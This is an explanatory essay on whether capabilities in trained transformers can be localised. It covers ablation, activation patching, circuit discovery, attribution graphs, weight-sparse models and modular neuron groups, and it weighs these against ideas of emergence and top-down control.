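# Localisation and top-down control of emergent capabilities in trained neural networks

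## The question, the terms and the parts of a transformer

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. During training they pick up abilities that nobody programmed into them, such as adding numbers, writing working code and finding rhymes. Localisation is the attempt to trace such an ability to particular parts of the trained network. Some researchers trace it to a few small parts, and others to larger groups of parts that related tasks share. Still others hold that the ability belongs to the organisation of the whole network and should be studied or controlled at that level.

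In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. An attention head is a small unit that carries information from one word to another. Accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell by 60 percentage points on average, while accuracy on general language tests fell by one point. In a preliminary experiment, for which they give no figures, they kept the heads that a task depended on and switched off most of the others, and the model performed poorly. Arithmetic in this model therefore depends on those five heads but apparently also on other parts of the model, so it is unclear in what sense the ability is located in the five heads.

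### How a transformer works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

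Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps, on an enormous body of text, so that the network assigns that text a higher probability. Arithmetic isn't an explicit part of this objective, but a network that can add will predict what follows "17 + 25 =" better than one that can't, and training keeps the parameter changes that improve prediction.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer in terms of its residual stream. The network first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

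The parts come in layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions: a head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, takes a weighted mixture of what it finds there, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Then comes the MLP block ("multilayer perceptron"; the primer calls it a feedforward network), which works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a single number, its activation, and that number sets how strongly the neuron's own fixed output vector goes into the sum:

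stream after attention = stream before + sum of the heads' outputs

stream after MLP = stream after attention + Σᵤ (activation of neuron u) × (output vector of neuron u)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Researchers usually divide a transformer into components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) or, more finely, into neurons. The choice greatly changes the number of places where an ability might be located. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked mainly with models of two to four billion parameters, which had 234 to 1,188 components but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

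Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the final score for a token is, leaving aside some rescaling steps, a sum with one term for each component and one for the original embedding. This sum alone can't show where an ability is located, because each component's output depends on what earlier components have written. A head in layer 2 may contribute nothing directly to the answer and still be indispensable, because an MLP block in layer 20 depends on the head's output. Finding such indirect effects requires changing something inside the network and observing the result.

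### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest interference is ablation, which means replacing a unit's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and running the model again. If performance drops, the unit mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement can push the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, and some of the damage may then come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the unit's output.

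Ablation is also imprecise. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states a fact about a location. Ablating a unit destroys whichever of these it carried, while activation patching changes only one of them. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for each place in the network shows where the identity of the landmark matters. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the source would instead show where the language of the text matters.

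Patching can run in two directions. Copying an activation from an altered prompt into a normal run ("noising") shows which units the behaviour needs. Copying an activation from a normal run into an altered one ("denoising") shows which units are enough to restore the behaviour. If the output requires both unit A and unit B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both, but restoring only one has no effect, so denoising misses both. If either unit is enough by itself, denoising finds both and noising misses both, because the intact unit compensates for the corrupted one. Some real models have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so a plain ablation would have shown less than a third of the original head's normal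 contribution.

A successful restoration can also make a unit seem more important than it is. In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to bring back "Prize", but that output depends on the head's copying, so the neuron could not have produced it alone. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network for protein sequences, uses a harder test. It zeroes every component except the supposed circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. The arithmetic heads seem to fail this kind of test.

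A single intervention therefore proves little. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers the evidence strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler substitute for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to find the circuit.

### What "localised" can mean

The claim that a capability sits in a set of units can mean any of four things. All four appear in Li and Subramani's account of how to evaluate a circuit, which is a sparse set of units and connections thought to carry out one behaviour.

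*Necessity* means that removing the units damages the task. Removing anything costs a network some capacity, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

*Sufficiency* means that the units still perform the task when everything else has been removed or neutralised.

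*Specificity* means that removing the units damages this task more than other tasks. Bair and colleagues test this by removing one set of heads and comparing the effect across benchmarks. Li and Subramani instead hold the task fixed and test whether removing its own circuit reduces performance more than removing the circuits of other tasks.

*Consistency* means that the same units recur across examples of the task. Li and Subramani find the most important units for each example separately, collect those that appear in at least half of the examples (they also try stricter cut-offs), and compute what share of an average example's units the collection covers. They call this share "reuse".

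Suppose a model scores 80 per cent on both arithmetic and reading comprehension, and researchers propose four different sets of units as the location of its arithmetic ability. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Units | Arithmetic, units removed | Reading, units removed | Arithmetic, only these units kept | Reuse across arithmetic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 20% | 79% | 3% | 85% |
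| Set B | 5% | 8% | 4% | 90% |
| Set C | 77% | 79% | 70% | 80% |
| Set D | 25% | 76% | 2% | 6% |
| Random units | 78% | 78% | 0% | – |

Set A has a necessity of (78 − 20) / 80, or about 0.73, and is specific and consistent, but it cannot do arithmetic alone. This resembles the case of the five heads. Set B is more necessary, at about 0.91, but less informative, because reading collapses along with arithmetic when it is removed. Its units do something that every task requires. Set C can do most of the arithmetic alone, but removing it barely affects the model's performance, presumably because other units can do the same job. Removing set D causes large and specific damage, but the set covers very little of what any one sum relies on, so a description of D would leave out most of how the model adds.

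The claim that arithmetic "is in" set A is correct if it means that removing A would damage the model's arithmetic, but wrong if it means that transplanting A into another model would give that model the ability. I think that in many disagreements over localisation, one side has shown that a set of components is necessary and the other denies that it is sufficient.

### The precedent in brain research

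Neurologists had a similar argument long before. In 1861 Paul Broca linked speech to a region of the frontal lobe, and by 1870 experimenters had located a motor area in the cortex. Localisation of function became the popular view. The American psychologist Karl Lashley (1890–1958) challenged it after removing pieces of cortex from rats that had learned to run mazes. He proposed two principles. Under *mass action*, the loss of a complex function depends on how much tissue is removed, not on which tissue. Under *equipotentiality*, any intact part of the relevant area can take over the functions of the destroyed parts. Neither view proved entirely right. Surgeons still stimulate the cortex electrically before some operations to find and spare the areas for movement and language, but memory has proved much harder to localise.

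Predictions from Lashley's principles carry over to a transformer. If mass action held for arithmetic, disabling any five heads would do about as much harm as disabling any other five, but Bair and colleagues found that disabling five random heads did little. Equipotentiality is harder to rule out. It implies that a unit can look dispensable because others take over its function, as set C does and backup heads partly do.

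### Three meanings of "emergent"

People who doubt that an ability has a location often call it emergent, a word with several senses. Rogers and Luccioni, in *Position* (2023), counted at least four in research on language models alone. Three senses matter for localisation.

Under one definition, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), an ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present ...". On three-digit addition, a standard example, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1, 8 and 80 per cent respectively. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), academic work uses this definition most, although researchers dispute whether the jumps are as sudden as they look.

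In another sense of the word, behaviour is emergent if it was learned and not designed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) calls behaviour emergent when it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Almost everything a language model does is emergent by this definition. Rogers and Luccioni suggest using "learned" instead when the word means only that a model picked something up from its training text. They also see no evidence for the stronger claim that models have abilities for which the training text offered no basis, since nobody has a method for tracing an output back to all the text that might have contributed to it.

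In the oldest sense of emergence, a whole has properties that its parts do not explain. The philosopher C. D. Broad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of some wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) places language models in this tradition and links their abilities to the dynamics of parts and relations "inside the whole system". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, set a weaker condition than Broad's: a small number of macro variables, coarse quantities computed from many units, must predict the system's behaviour without reference to the details. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water behaves from quantities such as pressure, which no single molecule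 has. They argue that a jump in a test score cannot establish this kind of emergence, because doing so requires finding the macro variables inside the network. They consider the evidence from language models incomplete. Rogers and Luccioni are more willing to grant that language models have emergent properties in the philosophers' sense, but they think a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative has them too.

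Only the whole-and-part sense of emergence competes with localisation. A capability can be absent from a small model, present in a large one and learned entirely from text, and still depend on a few attention heads. This dependence does not refute the claim about wholes either. If those heads are necessary but not sufficient, the rest of the network must also contribute, and it remains open how much of that contribution exists only when the parts are combined.

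### Three meanings of "top-down"

"Top-down" also has several meanings. It can describe a research strategy that starts from something the whole model does, such as answering honestly, and looks for a large-scale pattern of activity that accompanies it before asking which neurons are involved. A bottom-up strategy starts from neurons and connections and builds towards behaviour. Choosing either strategy doesn't commit a researcher to a view of how the network is organised.

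It can also describe control, where one internal variable governs many units at once. Krakauer and colleagues write that high-level descriptions "provide levers for control and design", much as a central bank acts on millions of borrowers through one interest rate. The residual stream makes such a lever plausible in a transformer because later components read from the same vector. A direction is a vector along which some property of the model's processing varies, and changing the residual stream along one direction can affect many later components together.

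Finally, downward causation is the philosophical claim that a whole, or a higher level of organisation, causally affects its own parts. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that psychological constructs can causally change a neural network. In their example, humans and monkeys can both learn a set of associations by trial and error, and in doing so they form a particular pattern of activity across many neurons in the hippocampus. A human who hears the rule explained can form the same pattern within minutes. A sceptic will answer that understanding a sentence is itself something neurons do, so neurons have changed other neurons and the whole has added nothing. The same reply can be made about a transformer. A direction in the residual stream is a sum of what components wrote there, and one can use it to control the model without believing that the whole acts on its parts.

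## The circuit view: small subnetworks carry out each task

On the circuit view, explaining a behaviour means knowing which few units produce it, what each one computes and how they connect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole model as a graph, with neurons, heads and embeddings as nodes and their interactions as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph. By this standard, the five arithmetic heads of Bair and colleagues are only a start, since ablating them doesn't show what each head computes or which other units use its output. A full circuit would amount to an algorithm that researchers could use to predict some of the model's mistakes.

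### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery starts with a task whose answer is a single token, and with pairs of prompts that differ only in what decides the answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", but changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. They usually measure the logit difference, which here is the model's pre-softmax score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next, cancels out.

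Then comes activation patching. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and copying one unit's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 2.0. The unit recovers three quarters of the effect:

recovered effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the clean result. A patch that pushes the model further towards the wrong name scores below 0. The scores of different units need not add up to 1, because if one head passes the decisive information to another, restoring either one may give the same score of 0.75.

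To find the connections, researchers change only what one unit sends to another, a technique Wang and colleagues call path patching. Finally, they prune the circuit by discarding units and connections with small effects, then test whether what remains is enough to produce the behaviour. If the cut-off is too lenient, the circuit is too large to understand, but making it stricter means the circuit reproduces less of the behaviour.

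Patching each unit separately takes one run of the model per unit. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, but expensive for the hundreds of thousands of neurons in a model with a few billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes as the activation moves away from its corrupted value. If a unit outputs a list of numbers, one multiplies entry by entry and adds the results. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient for every unit in one backward pass, so two forward runs and one backward pass cover the whole network. If the unit above had an activation of 0.5 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the clean run, with a gradient of 1.2, the estimated rise would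 be 2.4. The estimated score would be 0.6, compared with a true score of 0.75.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from the corrupted activation to the clean one. This assumption often fails for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the correct position's score minus the other's rises from −6 in the corrupted run to +6 in the clean run. The softmax turns these differences into attention weights of about 0.002 and 0.998 on the correct position. But the curve is almost flat at −6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is only 0.03. Ferrando and colleagues describe the same problem, known as gradient saturation, in methods that score the importance of input words. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at many points between the corrupted and clean activations. It needs more backward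 passes, but still far fewer runs than patching every neuron. Researchers can also use attribution patching to shortlist units and then patch those directly.

### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model that is tiny by present standards. The circuit carries out indirect object identification, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

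Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The second figure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same task and model, perhaps because it used a stricter criterion.

Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names as their corrupted prompts and worked backwards from the output. Three *name mover heads* in late layers had the largest direct effect in favour of the right answer. At the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed many names through each head's output matrix. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with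 less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The name movers would copy "John" as readily if they attended to it. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") prevent this by changing the queries that direct the name movers' attention. When the researchers replaced these heads' signal with one from a corrupted prompt, the name movers attended more to "John". The signal carries both the identity of the repeated name and the position of its earlier occurrence, and the position matters more.

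The S-inhibition heads get this information from the second "John", where two mechanisms detect the repetition. *Duplicate token heads* attend directly from the second "John" to the first. *Induction heads*, which normally help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, detect the repetition indirectly. *Previous token heads* have already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and the induction heads attend to the marked word.

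Two more classes of heads are not part of the simple algorithm. Two *negative name mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate may protect the model from overconfident mistakes. They discovered the eight *backup name mover heads* by accident. Disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because the backups took over. They guess that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model able to tolerate such losses.

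The seven classes contain 26 heads. When the researchers ablated all the other heads, the model kept 87 per cent of its logit difference. This is good evidence of sufficiency, but only for attention, because the researchers left the MLP blocks running. The model could not do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer were removed.

A sufficient circuit can also omit units that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, both should suffer equally. For any set of heads K,

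incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

Randomly chosen sets gave small differences, but a deliberate search found sets with differences of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect, so the circuit was missing something. A cruder circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, compared with 0.46 for the final circuit, but its gaps were easier to find with the completeness test. Anyone choosing between the two by how well they reproduced the behaviour would therefore have picked the worse explanation.

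The circuit correctly predicted that GPT-2, which relies on detecting repetition, would struggle when both names occur twice. Adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23 per cent. Mentioning John again instead gave a rate of only 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

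### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and neurons make awkward nodes for a circuit because many of them do several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Much recent work therefore builds circuits from *features*, which are units that a second network learns from the activations of the first. The second network is trained to keep only a few features active at once, and many of them correspond to recognisable concepts.

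In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such a network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks of two Anthropic models. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. In the other, an 18-layer test model, replacing the MLP blocks with features preserved the most likely next token on only 50 per cent of the test prompts.

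To study one prompt, the researchers close this gap artificially. They add the difference between the true MLP outputs and the imitation as "error nodes", and they fix the attention weights at the values that the original model computed. On that prompt the substitute now gives exactly the original's output. Direct effects between features have also become linear, so the researchers can draw them as an attribution graph, in which each edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

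A(s→t) = activation of s × connection strength from s to t

The edges entering a feature add up to its total input.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". There was also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers then tested the path in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which suggests that it works out the state before naming the capital.

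Most prompts do not give such clear results. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the published account covered a small fraction of the mechanism. On a representative prompt scored by Ameisen and colleagues, features supplied 80% of the important inputs to the graph's nodes and error nodes supplied the rest. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. Simplifying a graph leaves more unexplained. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the share of inputs explained from 87% to 70%.

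The graphs predict the effects of interventions moderately well. Across pairs of features, the influence a graph assigned to the first feature over the second had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured change in the second when the first was ablated. The predictions are much less accurate for effects many layers after the intervention.

A more basic gap is that the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did, because the method fixes the attention weights. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku's graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" and omits the matching of the two "Aunts". The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object task work by redirecting attention, so an attribution graph of that task would presumably have the same gap and explain less about attention than the older method did.

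Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations have since replicated and extended the technique together, in work published by Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability research. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a Google model that also processes images. The graphs are still large and laborious to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, which is still far more than anyone can read. The vision study relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph. *ADAG* (2026) automates that step by grouping the nodes and describing each group in words. It also uses the model's own MLP neurons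 as nodes, which avoids training a transcoder.

### Groups of features that are active together

A method that needs less computation groups features that become active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Their features came from sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the words of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then discarded features that are active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text. The remaining features formed separate groups, and usually only two or three of these had much effect on the answer.

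Asked for China's capital, for example, the model used one group for China and another for capital cities. The China group was identical when the question concerned the currency. Deng and colleagues then suppressed the groups that belonged to a question and amplified others, and counted how often the model answered the substituted question instead:

| Groups exchanged | Facts about countries | Translating words | Transforming verbs |
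|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (China → Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (capital → language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The results for countries support the circuit view well, because the same groups recur across prompts and recombining them has predictable effects. But with verbs, exchanging relations never succeeded when the target was a synonym, an antonym or the past tense, even though the model answered all the original questions correctly. Either the method misses the units responsible, or operations on words don't divide into interchangeable parts the way facts about countries do.

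### Training networks to have small circuits

All these methods try to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models of similar ability. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

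One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Early in the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, an attention head in layer 10 uses the output of the former to find the opening mark and copies the output of the latter, which gives the type. (Nodes here are single neurons and channels, much finer than whole heads.)

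Researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict when a model would make mistakes. One attention head in the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than an ablation score, because the researchers predicted the error from the mechanism and then found it in networks they hadn't used to discover the mechanism.

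Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. To partly address this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the "quote type" in the sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not the case in dense models.

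### Parts and their organisation

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a philosophical account of the circuit view in which both the parts and their arrangement matter. Critics sometimes take the view to mean that only the parts do. Kästner and Crook borrow their model of explanation from the life sciences, where researchers break a function into sub-functions, assign each to a part and then put the system back together. They argue that such work should uncover the functional organisation of networks, "the organized activities of their functionally relevant components". They call the resulting understanding holistic, and add that this need not conflict with reductionist methods.

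Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how simple edge detectors combine into detectors of lines and then of curves. One of the researchers then built a network with the same structure, setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This reconstruction required knowing both which neurons were involved and how they connect.

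Defenders of the circuit view can therefore agree with holists that organisation produces the behaviour. The two sides disagree about whether that organisation divides into pieces small enough to describe one at a time. The five arithmetic heads cannot do arithmetic alone, but this doesn't count against the circuit view if the other parts they depend on can be found and are reasonably few.

### The objection from narrow tasks

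It is hard to judge from tasks involving names, quotation marks and state capitals whether broader capabilities depend on only a few components. A capability such as arithmetic or programming covers a huge range of inputs, and researchers have mostly chosen tasks that looked tractable. Wang and colleagues answer that biologists learn about life in general from a few model organisms. Lindsey and colleagues claim less, calling their cases "existence proofs" and admitting that their tools bias the selection. Kästner and Crook expect findings to carry over from one network to another, because networks that solve the same hard problems efficiently should resemble each other. The evidence is mixed. The long-list error did carry over to dense models, but when Wang and colleagues looked at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither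 name.

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds by testing it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This let them describe each feature's activity over the whole domain instead of on a few chosen prompts. Some features detect a particular number in the question. Others act like entries in a lookup table. For example, a feature of this kind responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes features for answers that end in 5. Parallel paths estimate the size of the sum. Most connections between features made sense in these terms across all the sums.

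This circuit performs something close to a capability, but it isn't small like the string-closing circuit. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition, at most about 1 per cent of the features in any of the transcoders trained for that model. The circuit is therefore still sparse, but it consists of many overlapping rules of thumb, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Programming or legal reasoning would presumably need a far larger circuit. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

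## The modular view: related abilities share specialised neurons and heads

A capability too large to describe as a readable circuit may still rely on a part of the network that does little else. On the modular view, training divides a model into groups of units that specialise in broad kinds of task. Adding numbers and solving equations would then share many neurons with each other but few with working out why someone is upset. To identify such a module, researchers need to know which tasks depend on it, but not what each of its units computes. The modular view is therefore less specific than the circuit view, but it covers whole capabilities, which most circuit researchers have avoided making claims about.

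Nothing in an ordinary transformer requires this division, so any modules would have to arise from training alone. Every MLP block reads the same residual stream, any neuron can respond to any pattern in it, and the training objective rewards correct predictions however the network produces them. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because their designers replace the MLP block with many parallel ones and train a router to send each token to a few of them.

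### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for modules in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network in the human brain:

- eight language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject;
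- 20 formal reasoning tasks, of which nine involve arithmetic, four logic, and seven code and algorithms;
- nine physical reasoning tasks, such as judging whether an object floats or sinks;
- nine social reasoning tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

Each task consists of paired prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the difference. They added up the estimates over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Then they compared the sets for every two tasks:

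overlap = neurons in both sets / neurons in at least one set

The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain share about 23 per cent of their neurons, and two tasks from different domains about 6 per cent. The difference is clear, but the domains are not fully separate. Two randomly chosen sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even unrelated tasks share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance. Part of this excess must arise because the important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers.

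The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. These groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no better agreement than chance. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, the result can't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups. The pattern was similar in all six models, where overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as overlap across domains.

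Overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons matter, so Han and colleagues followed it with ablation. They took the neurons they had found for one task and disturbed them while the model performed another. While the model worked on "86 + 15 =", for instance, those neurons received the activations they would have had on "86 + 16 =". Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results for each domain vary a good deal (drops are in percentage points):

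| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Ablating its neurons: drop on its own tasks | Ablating its neurons: drop on other domains' tasks | Ablating other domains' neurons: drop on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

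The average within-domain drop of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, because 380 of the 580 within-domain task pairs are formal. If each domain counts equally, the average drop is about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are also very similar. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks use the same few operations on two or three numbers, written in digits or in words, so it would be surprising if they did not share neurons. Ablating social neurons lowered performance on other social tasks by only 7.9 points, and the difference between this and the cross-domain effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.074 in one direction and 0.146 in the other). The ablations therefore give good evidence for a language module and a formal reasoning module, but only weak evidence for a social one.

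### Double dissociation

Han and colleagues borrow the logic of these ablations from neuropsychology. Some patients with damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere lose much of their language but can still reason formally. This alone could mean that language needs more of some general resource than reasoning does, so it fails first when that resource is reduced. If damage elsewhere impairs formal reasoning but spares language, that explanation fails, because language can't need both more and less of the same resource than reasoning does. Neuropsychologists call the two results together a double dissociation.

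The table shows such a pattern for language. Ablating the language neurons hardly affects the other domains, and ablating the other domains' neurons hardly affects language. In a free-text example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. They set the top 5 per cent of either the language neurons or the physical reasoning neurons to zero. Without the language neurons, the model gave correct physics in faulty English, with misspellings such as "entangment". Without the physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but incorrectly that the heated band would return more closely to its original length.

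A double dissociation shows that two tasks don't depend on exactly the same units to the same degree, but the tasks may still share important units. Suppose grammar relies on groups A and C, and physical reasoning on groups B and C. Ablating A damages only grammar and ablating B damages only physical reasoning, which is a perfect double dissociation, even if C performs nine tenths of the computation in both tasks. Whether the result is evidence that the tasks are largely separate therefore depends on whether the search for important neurons would have found C.

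### What pairs of similar prompts leave out

Han and colleagues' search would probably miss much of C. Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts. A neuron that responds to any addition problem might have an activation of 4.0 on both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Its score would be zero, even if the model could not add without it. A neuron that goes from 0.8 to 1.2 because the last digit has changed gets a positive score if the answer depends on that neuron. The main ablation has the same limitation, since replacing 4.0 with 4.0 changes nothing. Both methods therefore miss processing that is the same on both prompts, such as recognising the operation or keeping to the required format, which is also the kind that different domains are most likely to share.

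The study also scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt, which leaves out most of the model's processing of the problem, and it doesn't examine attention heads.

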